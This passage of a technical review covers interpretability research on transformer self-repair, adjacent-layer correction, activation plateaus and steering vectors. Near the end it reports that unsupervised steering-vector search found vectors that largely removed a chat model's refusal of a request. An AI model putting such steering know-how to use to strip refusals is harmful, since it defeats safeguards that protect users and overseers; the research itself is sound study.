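One response is to shrink the steered stream back to its original length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) compared additive and length-preserving methods across seven models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. When they turned the stream strongly toward a concept, the text was most fluent if they also made the stream 20% longer than the original, and the steered behaviour changed little. This happened even though concepts such as sentiment and toxicity were readable from the activation's direction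 and almost unreadable from its length, which seems to favour preserving the length. They suggest that a longer stream leaves more room for other information. The next layer divides by the length, so it receives the same input at either length. The extra length must therefore act by reducing the weight of later layers' outputs relative to the stream's existing contents.

### Repair as a by-product of the intervention

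Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. The normalization results changed their view, because this repair results from ablations changing the length of the stream, which changes the scale that the normalization divides by. Ablation can put a model in a state that no input would produce, and training did not select for sensible behavior in such states. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many other cases of self-repair may also be uninteresting side effects of these states.

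The argument that self-repair is a by-product is convincing for the normalization, since the formula needs no mechanism that detects damage, but it is weaker as a general account. Rushing and Nanda say their results don't imply that all self-repair is a by-product, and most of the backup heads' response in GPT-2 Small remains when the scale is frozen. McGrath and colleagues' measurement of compensation in Chinchilla also excludes rescaling, because they froze the scale when summing the changes in later layers. Repair by copy suppression is a by-product in a different sense, since it comes from heads performing their usual function.

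Even if this effect is a by-product, it still occurs during steering. A steered model is also in an unusual state, and it divides by the larger scale while producing text.

Rushing and Nanda recommend limiting how far an intervention takes the model from its ordinary states, either by freezing the normalization scale during the ablation or by avoiding zero ablation. They also mention path patching, the method Wang and colleagues used to trace the indirect-object circuit. Avoiding zero ablation is not enough on its own, since mean ablation shrank the scale on nearly 99% of the tokens in Rushing and Nanda's example.

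Freezing the scale deals with the problem more directly and shows which components responded, but an ordinary run is still needed to see what the model will output. Comparing the two runs separates the components' contribution from the normalization's. The experimenter also has to decide which scales to freeze, since freezing only the final scale still lets the normalizations before the later layers respond.

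## Layers that reverse part of the layer before them

Many recent models show some of the compensation described so far even in undisturbed runs, because each layer's output partly opposes the output of the layer just before it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. An earlier version of the study appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

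The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where direct effects, and so most studies of self-repair, reveal little.

### How strongly neighbouring layers oppose each other

The researchers combined what a layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream at one token into a single vector. For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors at the same token and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The average would be zero if the later layer only added new content, positive if it reinforced what the earlier layer added, and negative if it reversed part of it.

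The cosine similarity between the updates from neighbouring layers was negative, averaging about −0.2. It was usually between −0.15 and −0.3 and sometimes as low as −0.4. Updates from layers further apart were orthogonal or slightly aligned. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

A cosine of −0.2 between the outputs of two neighbouring layers indicates modest opposition. If each output has length 10, the later layer removes 2 units of the earlier one's output and leaves 8. The rest of the later layer's output, with length about 9.8, is orthogonal to the earlier layer's. But the cosine is a net measure across all directions, so a layer could fully cancel some parts of the previous output while strengthening others.

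The opposition is too large to be chance. Random vectors with 4,096 entries have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations below zero. Accidental overlap is more likely between real layer outputs, because 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of their variance in layers 4 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. Patrawala and colleagues therefore paired one layer's output with the next layer's output at a different token. These cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is still about three standard deviations below the mean. This comparison also rules out the possibility that neighbouring layers simply add fixed, opposite vectors at every token, because the mismatched pairs would then be opposed too.

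Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the whole residual stream it reads, using ten maths problems in Llama 3.1 70B. The first few layers mostly reinforce the stream, while the rest of the first half tend to oppose it. Around the middle, the layers switch to strengthening what is already there. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same sequence in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The switch mostly came between 55% and 75% of the way through the model, and its position didn't vary consistently with model size, problem difficulty or further training on long reasoning.

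A layer that opposes the whole stream may be removing something written much earlier, not what the previous layer wrote. The two depth studies therefore support the claim that the early and middle layers remove a lot, but only the Berkeley study shows that they mostly remove what the layer immediately before them wrote. Csordás and colleagues also note that the cosine doesn't capture any new content a layer writes while it erases.

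### Training, architecture and type of token

Adjacent-layer correction develops during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The Berkeley researchers checked seven saved stages of training for each of three OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI releases with their intermediate versions. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training. It first appeared in the middle layers at 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, then grew stronger and spread to more layers.

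MLP layers oppose earlier layers the most. Their outputs point against those of the previous MLP layer and of the attention layers before them. Attention layers' outputs point against those of earlier MLP layers but align with one another. In McGrath and colleagues' study of Chinchilla, late MLP layers also lowered the answer token's logit in ordinary runs, although that study measured the effect on a single logit, whereas the comparisons here use the whole output vector.

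One possible cause is the normalization before each attention and MLP layer, which removes information about the residual stream's length. A layer might therefore write too much, and the next layer would reverse part of it. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the reversal also appears in OLMo 2, which doesn't rescale each layer's input, and in Gemma 2, which normalizes each layer's output as well as its input and so should have a more predictable stream length. The reversal is stronger in Gemma 2 than in the first Gemma.

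Dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi-3 are exceptions. Both apply it after their attention and MLP layers, and Phi-3 is otherwise based on Llama 2. Dropout could plausibly discourage correction, because a layer that had learned to cancel part of the previous layer's output would add an error whenever dropout had already removed that part. Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout only as a possibility and didn't train matched models to test it.

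Some tokens get more correction than others. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer 100 writing requests and, at each token, counted a correction for every neighbouring pair of layers with a cosine below −0.1. They chose this cutoff because the cosines form a large group around −0.2 and a small one around +0.1, with a dip between them. Newlines average 12.4 corrections across the model's 31 neighbouring pairs, and the word "sustainability" averages 7.6. Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation also have high counts, while ordinary words such as "cognitive" and "innovation" have low ones.

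They attribute this to context. The meaning of "202" depends on the digits around it, and the role of a colon depends on the sentence, while "sustainability" means much the same everywhere. In 2,000 long documents, they found about one more correction per token for each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text. The marker that opens every text has nothing before it, and in Llama it has no corrections.

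Some of the high scores are weaker evidence than they look. "Jul" occurs 100 times in the 100 documents and has exactly 14 corrections each time, and "Today" has exactly 13. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so identical counts suggest that these words come from a fixed header that opens every conversation. The 100 occurrences would then be copies of a single measurement. These tokens score among the highest even though a header comes near the start, where tokens have little context.

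### Scaling one layer's output

Two neighbouring layers could oppose each other because both respond to something earlier, which Rushing and Nanda wouldn't count as erasure. To test for a direct link, the researchers changed the output of layer i, here called a, and recorded what layer i+1 wrote in response. They added αa to the input of layer i+1, so that this layer received (1 + α) times the usual amount:

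input to layer i+1 = (stream before layer i) + (1 + α)a

The experiment multiplies a, the original output of layer i, by 1 + α, so α = 0 leaves the run unchanged, α = 1 doubles the output, and α = −1 removes it. It varies α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measures the cosine between a and the new output of layer i+1.

Increasing a made layer i+1 write more strongly against it, and the relation was nearly linear. This held in every layer where correction occurs. Since nothing else in the input changed, layer i+1 must be responding to layer i's output and not just to a shared cause.

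When the researchers removed layer i's output altogether, the cosine became positive in some layers, most strongly in the earlier ones. In those cases, layer i+1 wrote part of what layer i would have written. They compare this to self-repair, but warn that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They also say the effect might come from repair mechanisms unrelated to the ordinary correction.

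When α exceeded 2, making layer i's output more than three times its usual size, the correction generally stopped growing and began to weaken, with some outliers. This may be because the correcting layer saturates, or because the normalization at its input reduces the effect of each further increase.

Since the researchers scaled only a, their experiment doesn't show that layer i+1 responds specifically to layer i's output. Layer i+1 receives a single vector, the sum of everything written so far, with no label showing which layer wrote which part. It might oppose any vector of a certain kind, whichever layer wrote it. It would then correct layer i's output most because that output is new, and older layers' outputs less because earlier corrections had already removed the parts that trigger a correction.

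### Directions that the next layer erases or amplifies

To find out which parts of a get corrected, Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian. Written J, it is a matrix that predicts how much layer i+1's output changes when its input changes by a small vector Δ. The change in the output is approximately JΔ, and since the layer adds its output to the stream, a disturbance that enters as Δ leaves as

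Δ + JΔ

Suppose JΔ = λΔ for some number λ, called an eigenvalue of J. The layer then multiplies the disturbance by 1 + λ. If λ = −1, the layer erases the disturbance. If λ = 0, the layer leaves it unchanged, and if λ = 0.5, the layer makes it 50% larger.

Most directions don't behave this neatly, because J usually turns a vector as well as stretching it. The researchers therefore asked only how much of the response lies along Δ itself, which is given by the product Δ · JΔ. This number stays the same if one replaces J with its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged), so it also stays the same for the average of the two, the symmetrized Jacobian

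J̄ = ½(J + Jᵀ)

This matrix always has real eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. Any disturbance splits into pieces along them, and

Δ · JΔ = Σ λₖqₖ²

where qₖ is the size of the piece along the k-th eigenvector. If 60% of a disturbance's squared length lies in directions with λ = −1 and 40% in directions with λ = +0.5, the sum is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4 of the squared length. The disturbance leaves with 60% of its size along its original direction.

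The researchers computed J̄ for 50 cases in which layer i+1 corrected layer i and 50 in which it didn't. For each case, they examined the eigenvalues of the 50 eigenvectors along which a has the largest components. Where correction occurred, the eigenvalues formed two clusters, a stronger one near −1 and another near +0.5, so the next layer erases some of the main directions in a almost completely and amplifies others. Where there was no correction, the eigenvalues had one peak, at zero.

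Negative eigenvalues were likely in the corrected group because the cases were sorted by whether the second layer opposed the first. It is more informative that the eigenvalues form two clusters, because a layer that shrank everything its predecessor wrote by a fifth would give a single cluster near −0.2. However, the 50 directions carry a little over 15% of the squared length of a, so the clusters describe only its most prominent parts. Across all directions, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative. Layer i+1 therefore opposes small disturbances in most directions, which fits the possibility that it isn't responding specifically to its predecessor's output.

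Symmetrizing also discards the turning. An eigenvalue of −1 in J̄ means that nothing is left along the original direction, and the disturbance may survive at right angles to it. Take a stream with only two dimensions and

J = [−1 −1; 1 −1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its symmetrized version has the eigenvalue −1 in every direction, which looks like complete erasure. But a disturbance (1, 0) leaves the layer as (0, 1), with its full length, a quarter turn away. After a second layer with the same Jacobian it becomes (−1, 0), again at full length and now pointing backwards. Multiplying the two factors of 1 + λ would have given 0 × 0 = 0.

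Real layers also rotate vectors. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average layer Jacobian J̄ come in complex pairs, in every layer of the three models studied. Complex pairs correspond to rotation, and a symmetric matrix has no complex eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of J̄ also differ from layer to layer and from token to token, since each Jacobian depends on the activations at that point. For both reasons, one can't calculate how much of a disturbance remains after ten layers by multiplying ten factors, one per layer.

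The analysis also holds only for small changes. The Jacobian's prediction of the layer's response was off by about 5% for disturbances up to a tenth the size of a, but steering vectors are often much larger than these disturbances.

### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and that the next layer, whose attention heads bring in more context, removes the ones that don't fit. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might write features for a number in the hundreds, the thousands and the millions. The next layer would use information from the earlier digits to remove the first two and leave the one for millions.

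The hypothesis fits much of the evidence. It would explain why correction is selective, why both attention and MLP layers take part, and why correction is common on numbers and later in a text. It would also explain why correction occurs in the first two-thirds of the layers, where models are thought to build up information about each token.

The researchers say they didn't test whether the next layer erases candidates that are wrong in context. They didn't identify what any erased direction means, and the eigenvectors of a Jacobian needn't correspond to features such as "thousand". A test would have to show that the erased content is a wrong candidate on a particular token, and that the next layer keeps the same content when the context makes it right.

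Propose-and-reject also has to explain why the removal happens as early as the next layer. If layers deleted information to free space or because it was no longer needed, any later layer could do it after several others had used the information. When the next layer deletes it, only that layer can read it. The researchers don't know whether this immediate deletion is efficient or a side effect of the architecture. They propose changing the architecture to reduce correction and checking whether the model then predicts text better.

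If the hypothesis is right, the residual stream at any layer contains both lasting content and tentative content that later layers will soon remove. Tools that list the features present at one layer, such as sparse autoencoders, can't distinguish the two. The researchers think this may be why so many of the listed features seem unrelated to the text. They also suspect that steering often needs very large vectors because the change has to survive correction by later layers.

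### Correction and repair as one response

The straight line in the scaling experiment suggests a simple explanation for both ordinary correction and repair after ablation. For example, if layer i's ordinary output measures 1 along a, and layer i+1 receives s times that output, layer i+1 might write 0.1 − 0.3s in the same direction. These numbers are invented, but the experiment found a line of this shape.

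| Amount of layer i's output (s) | Layer i+1 writes | Total after layer i+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 (ordinary run) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 (doubled) | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the ordinary run, layer i writes +1 and layer i+1 writes −0.2, so layer i+1 looks like a corrector. Removing layer i's output makes layer i+1 write +0.1, so it looks like a backup. The total falls by 0.7 instead of 1, so the self-repair formula gives 0.3, of which 0.2 is opposition that has stopped and 0.1 is new support. Doubling layer i's output raises the total by 0.7 instead of 1, so layer i+1 also cancels 30% of an injection. A fixed slope of −0.3 in layer i+1's response to layer i produces all three results without any damage detection.

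This has the same form as the straight-line law of Ahmad and colleagues. The positive cosines at α = −1 would then come from the line's constant term (0.1 in the example), which the layer computes from the rest of the stream.

No experiment has connected the two sets of results. The Berkeley study measured the angle of one layer's immediate response, not the effect on any logit, so it gives no estimate of self-repair. The cosine can also change because the rest of layer i+1's output grows or shrinks, so a linear trend in the cosine is weaker evidence than a linear trend in the amount written. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues highlight are three to twelve layers after the neurons they respond to, whereas the correction in the Berkeley study is confined to the next layer.

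GPT-2 is the hardest model to fit into a single account. It shows no adjacent-layer correction, yet it has the backup name movers and copy-suppressing heads described earlier, and most of the heads tested in it follow the straight-line law. Self-repair therefore doesn't require neighbouring layers to oppose each other in general. A weaker version of the account could still hold, in which many components respond roughly linearly to what came before, but the opposition falls mainly on the previous layer only in some models.

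Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers has a mild effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict a correction aimed at the previous layer, because they used GPT-2, where the correction is absent, and Pythia, which wasn't among the seven families. The same swap in a Llama 3 or Gemma model would show whether the correction depends on the order of the layers. A more direct test of the shared account would remove one layer's output in such a model, measure the repair in logits, and check whether the slope from the scaling experiment predicts it.

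## Small perturbations that die out, and the directions that get through

Steering vectors are usually too large for a Jacobian to predict their effect, and a model's response to a growing change is far from linear. Moving an activation slightly from its ordinary value hardly affects later activations or the output, but moving it further in the same direction eventually changes the output sharply. Researchers call the region where little changes an activation plateau.

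The experiments in this section add to an activation or replace it with another. None removes a component, so they concern resistance to injections, not self-repair.

### How far an activation can move

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token pieces of web text and disturbed the residual stream early in the model, at the last token. They rotated the activation toward a random direction, keeping its length constant, and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. In their example, the output barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°, a disturbance about two thirds as long as the activation itself (2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68).

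They then started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution and found no plateau. GPT-2 Small is therefore insensitive around activations that real text produces, but not everywhere.

KL divergence exaggerates how sharp the edge is. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a step-shaped KL curve even when they changed the stream steadily just before the unembedding, where no later layer could counteract the change. They therefore measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed streams after the last layer. This distance grows linearly at first and then rises steeply, so a small injection still has a weak effect inside the plateau.

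### Moving from one text to another

Random directions lead nowhere in particular. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved activations from one real text to another. They took two prompts, recorded the activations A and B after the first layer at the last token, and ran the first prompt with the mixture A + α(B − A) in place of A. The measure is

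d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F(X) is the final residual stream when the later layers start from X. They divided d(α) by d(1), the distance at the end of the path, so each curve runs from 0 to 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". For pairs like this, the curve in Qwen2-0.5B stayed low, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. It was close to a straight line for pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust" rising from a book. The researchers conclude that activations fall into stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that the "very" and "in" prompts lie in different regions while the "mist" and "dust" prompts lie in the same one.

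The levelling off at the far end matters for steering, because the same layers that weaken a small push may complete a large one. An activation that is 80% B and 20% A gives nearly the output of B, so the later layers have moved it the rest of the way. Giglemiani and colleagues saw most jumps in GPT-2 Small between 30% and 70% of the way from A to B, and suggest that the model treats the smaller share as noise on either side. This would apply only to a vector that moves the activation into the region of some other real text, since otherwise there is no such region for the later layers to move it towards.

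Training produces the regions. The curves were almost straight in OLMo models with random weights and grew sharper during training. Larger models also had sharper curves in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families, measured on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The averages don't distinguish between more regions and sharper borders, but maps of the output over two-dimensional slices of activation space show borders sharpening and, in some slices, a region apparently splitting in two.

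A single neuron crossing its threshold can't explain the jump. Neurons with an on/off threshold divide activation space into very small cells, called polytopes, in which no neuron switches. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched during interpolations that seemed to cross one border between regions.

### Distance from the perturbed layer

Plateaus build up over many layers. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, the curve recorded just after the interpolated layer is nearly straight, and each further layer flattens its ends and steepens its middle. Interpolating at a later layer gives a gentler curve at the output, mostly because fewer layers remain to sharpen it. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpen the curve somewhat more than late ones. Janiak and colleagues also got smoother curves in Qwen2-1.5B when they interpolated after the seventh layer instead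 of the first, though a clear jump remained.

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come from the MLP layers. Holding the MLP outputs at their averages over the interpolation removes the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention layers changes the curves only a little. The plateaus are almost unchanged in the version of the model from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, so they don't require LayerNorm's rescaling. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2, and a model trained without LayerNorm from the start might behave differently.

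The Jacobians of the MLP layers are also small on the plateau and much larger at its edge. A Jacobian computed at an ordinary activation therefore describes a region of low sensitivity, and the layers respond quite differently to an injection large enough to push the activation out of that region.

### Real, synthetic and random activations

If activations are sums of features, an activation built from features should also have a plateau around it. Giglemiani and colleagues tried building activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a long list. In one version, they replaced each active latent with another that is active about as often. In a more careful version, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

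The first experiment moved real activations in GPT-2 Small toward four kinds of target, in steps of length 0.5. These activations typically have a length of about 56. The table gives the average distance moved when the final residual stream was changing fastest.

| Moving toward | Distance at the steepest point |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic activation with matched angles | 21.7 |
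| Synthetic activation without matched angles | 24.8 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 26.2 |

Perturbations toward real activations get through first, with those toward the careful imitations close behind. The second experiment started from each kind of activation and moved toward random points. The plateaus around real activations were clearly the flattest. Those around the careful imitations looked like those around random points, and those around the cruder imitations were even less flat. Real activations must have some further structure that gives them a plateau and that the latents and their angles to the strongest one don't capture.

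Results of this kind depend heavily on how the random direction is chosen. Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 post saying that he was less confident that directions toward real activations are especially sensitive, because a better baseline might explain much of the gap. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced that baseline. Earlier work had found that a sparse autoencoder's errors in reconstructing an activation damage the output far more than random changes of the same size, but the damage no longer looked unusual against the improved baseline. The paper also found that latents from sparser autoencoders, which use fewer latents per activation, had more influence on the output.

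### Why a network in superposition needs error correction

Plateaus are of theoretical interest because of superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many thousands that are nearly perpendicular. A network can assign a feature to each, provided only a few are active at a time.

Features whose directions are not orthogonal interfere with each other. Suppose a layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. If 30 other features are active, their overlaps add up to roughly √30 × 0.036 ≈ 0.2. The layer then reads about 0.2 instead of 0 for a feature that is off.

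Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied what happens when a network has to compute with such readings and not just store them. Their features are either 0 or 1, and a feature fₖ counts as represented with error ε if some vector rₖ satisfies

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

for every input x, where a(x) is the activation. They prove that a single MLP layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. But each such layer can enlarge the error in its input, and over many layers the error could grow exponentially. If it doubled at every layer, the reading of 0.2 would reach 0.8 after two more and look like a feature that is on.

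Their solution puts an error-correction layer between each pair of computing layers. It takes up to about d^1.5 features stored in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, and returns the same features with the error divided by a large constant. The network can then carry out a computation with many steps, using two layers per step. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, attribute the one-layer limit of an earlier construction to the same accumulation of errors. Their own construction removes the errors, so it works at any depth.

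An S-shaped function that moves each reading toward the nearer of 0 and 1, such as 3x² − 2x³, shows how error correction could produce a plateau. Applied three times, it turns a reading of 0.2 into 0.10, then 0.03, then 0.003, and a reading of 0.6 into 0.65, then 0.72, then 0.80. Small errors shrink toward 0, while a reading above 0.5 grows toward a full feature. More layers make this division sharper, as in GPT-2 Large. The function is an illustration, not the construction in the proof.

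The theory also gives a reason why perturbations of the same length can have different effects in different directions. A random perturbation of length 20 in 768 dimensions has a component of only about 0.7 along any given feature direction, so it may stay below every threshold. A perturbation of the same length along one feature direction changes that feature's reading by the full 20. Hänni and colleagues cite the GPT-2 plateaus as weak evidence for error correction in real models.

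It is weak partly because plateaus don't require superposition. A reader of the 2024 post argued that a model must be insensitive around real activations if it answers correctly and its correct answers don't depend on small differences in the text. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to need some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in this theory. The proofs also assume sparse on/off features and layers that don't add to a residual stream. In such a network, a perturbation disappears if the next layer's neurons don't respond to it, but in a transformer it stays in the residual stream until a component writes its opposite. Both cases can look like a plateau at the output.

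### The superellipse test

A more specific prediction is that a model should respond more readily to a perturbation along one feature than to one of the same length spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They didn't know the model's true features, so they used three kinds of candidate: frequently active autoencoder latents, directions from a search method called MELBO, and contrastive directions. A contrastive direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, 14 for concepts such as wealth and honesty, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages.

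The measurement for a pair of directions goes as follows.

1. Take the activation a after layer 2, at the last token of a five-token piece of web text.
2. Remove from each direction whatever lies along a, and from one of them whatever lies along the other, leaving unit vectors u₁ and u₂ at right angles to a and to each other.
3. Mix the two as u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂. At φ = 0 this is the first direction, at 90° the second, and at 45° an even mixture.
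4. Turn a toward the mixture by an angle α without changing its length: a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u(φ).
5. Run the later layers and measure how far the stream near the end of the model moves from its ordinary value. Take the median over 30 texts.
6. Increase α until this distance passes a threshold. The angle at which it does so is the plateau-breaking angle.

The threshold is half the maximum response of the less responsive of the two directions, so both are certain to cross it. Measuring near the end of the model leaves as many layers as possible for the plateau to form.

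To interpret the angles, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response to a perturbation v has the form

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p)

where the fᵢ are the special directions, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to each, F is some function and p is the number to be found. If u₁ and u₂ are two of the special directions and the others barely overlap with the mixture, the only quantities left are the two dot products, ‖a‖ sin α cos φ and ‖a‖ sin α sin φ. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed level. The breaking angles α₁ and α₂ for the pure directions give the two weights, and substituting them leaves

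(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse. Once each axis is scaled by its own breaking angle, the curve is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. At p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at the same angle as either one alone. Above 2, the curve bulges at the corners, so the mixture needs a larger angle. For wealth and gender, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points lay on average 1.2% from the curve.

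### Why p = 2 leaves no room for many features

At p = 2, the sum Σ wᵢ(fᵢ · v)² equals vᵀAv for a single matrix A, however many features there are. A has at most as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, so it can't single out thousands more feature directions than that. For example, with three equally weighted feature directions 60° apart in a plane, a unit perturbation along one of them gives a sum of squared cosines of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. A perturbation halfway between two of them gives ¾ + ¾ + 0 = 1.5, and every other angle in the plane also gives 1.5, so the response doesn't show where the features are.

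Unequal weights don't help, because if two features at right angles have weights 4 and 1, an even mixture of them scores 2.5, while the weaker feature alone scores 1. A p above 2 removes the restriction to d directions, but some mixtures may still score higher than some features.

### Results across directions and models

The table gives the average p for each kind of direction in Gemma-2-9B. The intervals allow for the choice of directions.

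| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Frequently active autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO (found by maximizing downstream change) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median for contrastive directions was 2.30, so a few pairs with high exponents raise the mean. The randomly paired differences are the most useful control because they vary as real activations do and lack only a shared concept. The 2024 result was weaker because it lacked this kind of baseline. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker because their interval nearly reaches 2.

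The mean p for contrastive directions stayed above 2, between 2.24 and 2.63, in five further models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also stayed in that range when the researchers changed the layers, the text, the threshold or the measure of response. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The plateaus in Gemma-2-9B are slightly surprising because Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the exception among the model families they studied. The procedures differ, so the two findings may be compatible.

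The true p may be higher than the measured one if contrastive directions only approximate the real features. The researchers tested this on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and stores 4 to 16 times as many known features as it has neurons. For the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was 2.3 to 2.6, close to the figure for real models. Approximate directions could therefore hide a larger p in real models, but this test doesn't show that they do. The network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on its exact values.

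Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also offer other explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference. Or real activations might lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, with later layers returning activations that are slightly off the surface to it. The researchers also searched for the directions with the highest p. They tentatively conclude that this turns up directions that don't otherwise behave like features, so a p above 2 may be necessary for a feature but isn't sufficient.

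### The size of the effect

A p of 2.4 sounds clearly different from 2, but the practical difference is small. For two equally sensitive directions in an even mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, and the superellipse equation becomes

2 · (sin α / (√2 sin α₁))^p = 1, so sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

| p | Extra sin α needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 2.4 | 6% |
| 3 | 12% |
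| 3.4 | 15% |
| no limit | 41% |

At p = 2.4, the mixture has to be pushed only about 6% further than a pure direction. If the formula held for an even mixture of n equally sensitive directions, the mixture would have to be pushed n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, or about 1.8 times as far for a thousand directions. The experiments tested only pairs, so this is an extrapolation.

The differences between individual directions are much larger. The researchers first planned to use one threshold for all directions but dropped it because the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive crossed it at tiny angles. Measured by KL divergence, sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70. That factor compares the two extremes and seems to describe the size of the response, while the 6% is a difference in angle for a typical mixture, so the two aren't directly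 comparable. Still, the differences between individual directions clearly matter more for someone choosing a steering vector.

Even a twofold difference between two directions' breaking points has a much larger effect than p. Suppose one direction breaks the plateau at sin α = 0.2 and another at 0.4. By the formula, an even mixture breaks it at 0.253 for p = 2 and at 0.263 for p = 2.4, both far below the weaker direction's 0.4. The superellipse test removes such differences by scaling each axis by its own breaking angle. It gives evidence that feature directions are special relative to their mixtures, but it does not explain why one feature is so much easier to push than another.

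### Directions chosen for their downstream effect

The spread in sensitivity makes it possible to search for directions that get through. MELBO, short for mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours, does this without labelled examples. It looks for a vector v of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a late layer as much as possible. In its simplest form it maximizes

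Σₜ ‖Zₜ(v) − Zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R

where Zₜ(v) is the late activation at token t with v added. The search adjusts v by gradient ascent. Each later run looks for a new vector at right angles to the ones already found.

If the vector's length R is too small, the text hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. In between, some vectors clearly change the model's behaviour while the text stays fluent. With random vectors of the same length, the model mostly rephrases its ordinary answer, as expected if those vectors stay on the plateau.

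Changing the activations a lot doesn't always change the behaviour, though. In one test, the search produced 32 vectors for a single request that the chat model Qwen-14B refuses. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, and another two largely removed the refusal, including in longer conversations.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* gives evidence that these vectors can be found from local information, even though the Jacobian at an ordinary activation covers only the plateau, where little happens. The method takes the Jacobian from an early layer to a late one and finds its leading singular vectors, the input directions whose small changes are magnified most. On tests of advanced-AI risks, the singular vectors steered about as well as MELBO vectors when judged by the logits of the first token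 and slightly worse when judged by generated text, and finding them took a fraction of the compute. So the directions that eventually leave the plateau are, at least in part, already the most responsive ones inside it. This fits the finding that the response there rises gently instead of staying at zero.

Both methods also steered more strongly than contrastive vectors, but contrastive directions had a higher average p than MELBO directions in the superellipse test. A high p is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a direction to be a good steering vector.

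### What the theory doesn't explain

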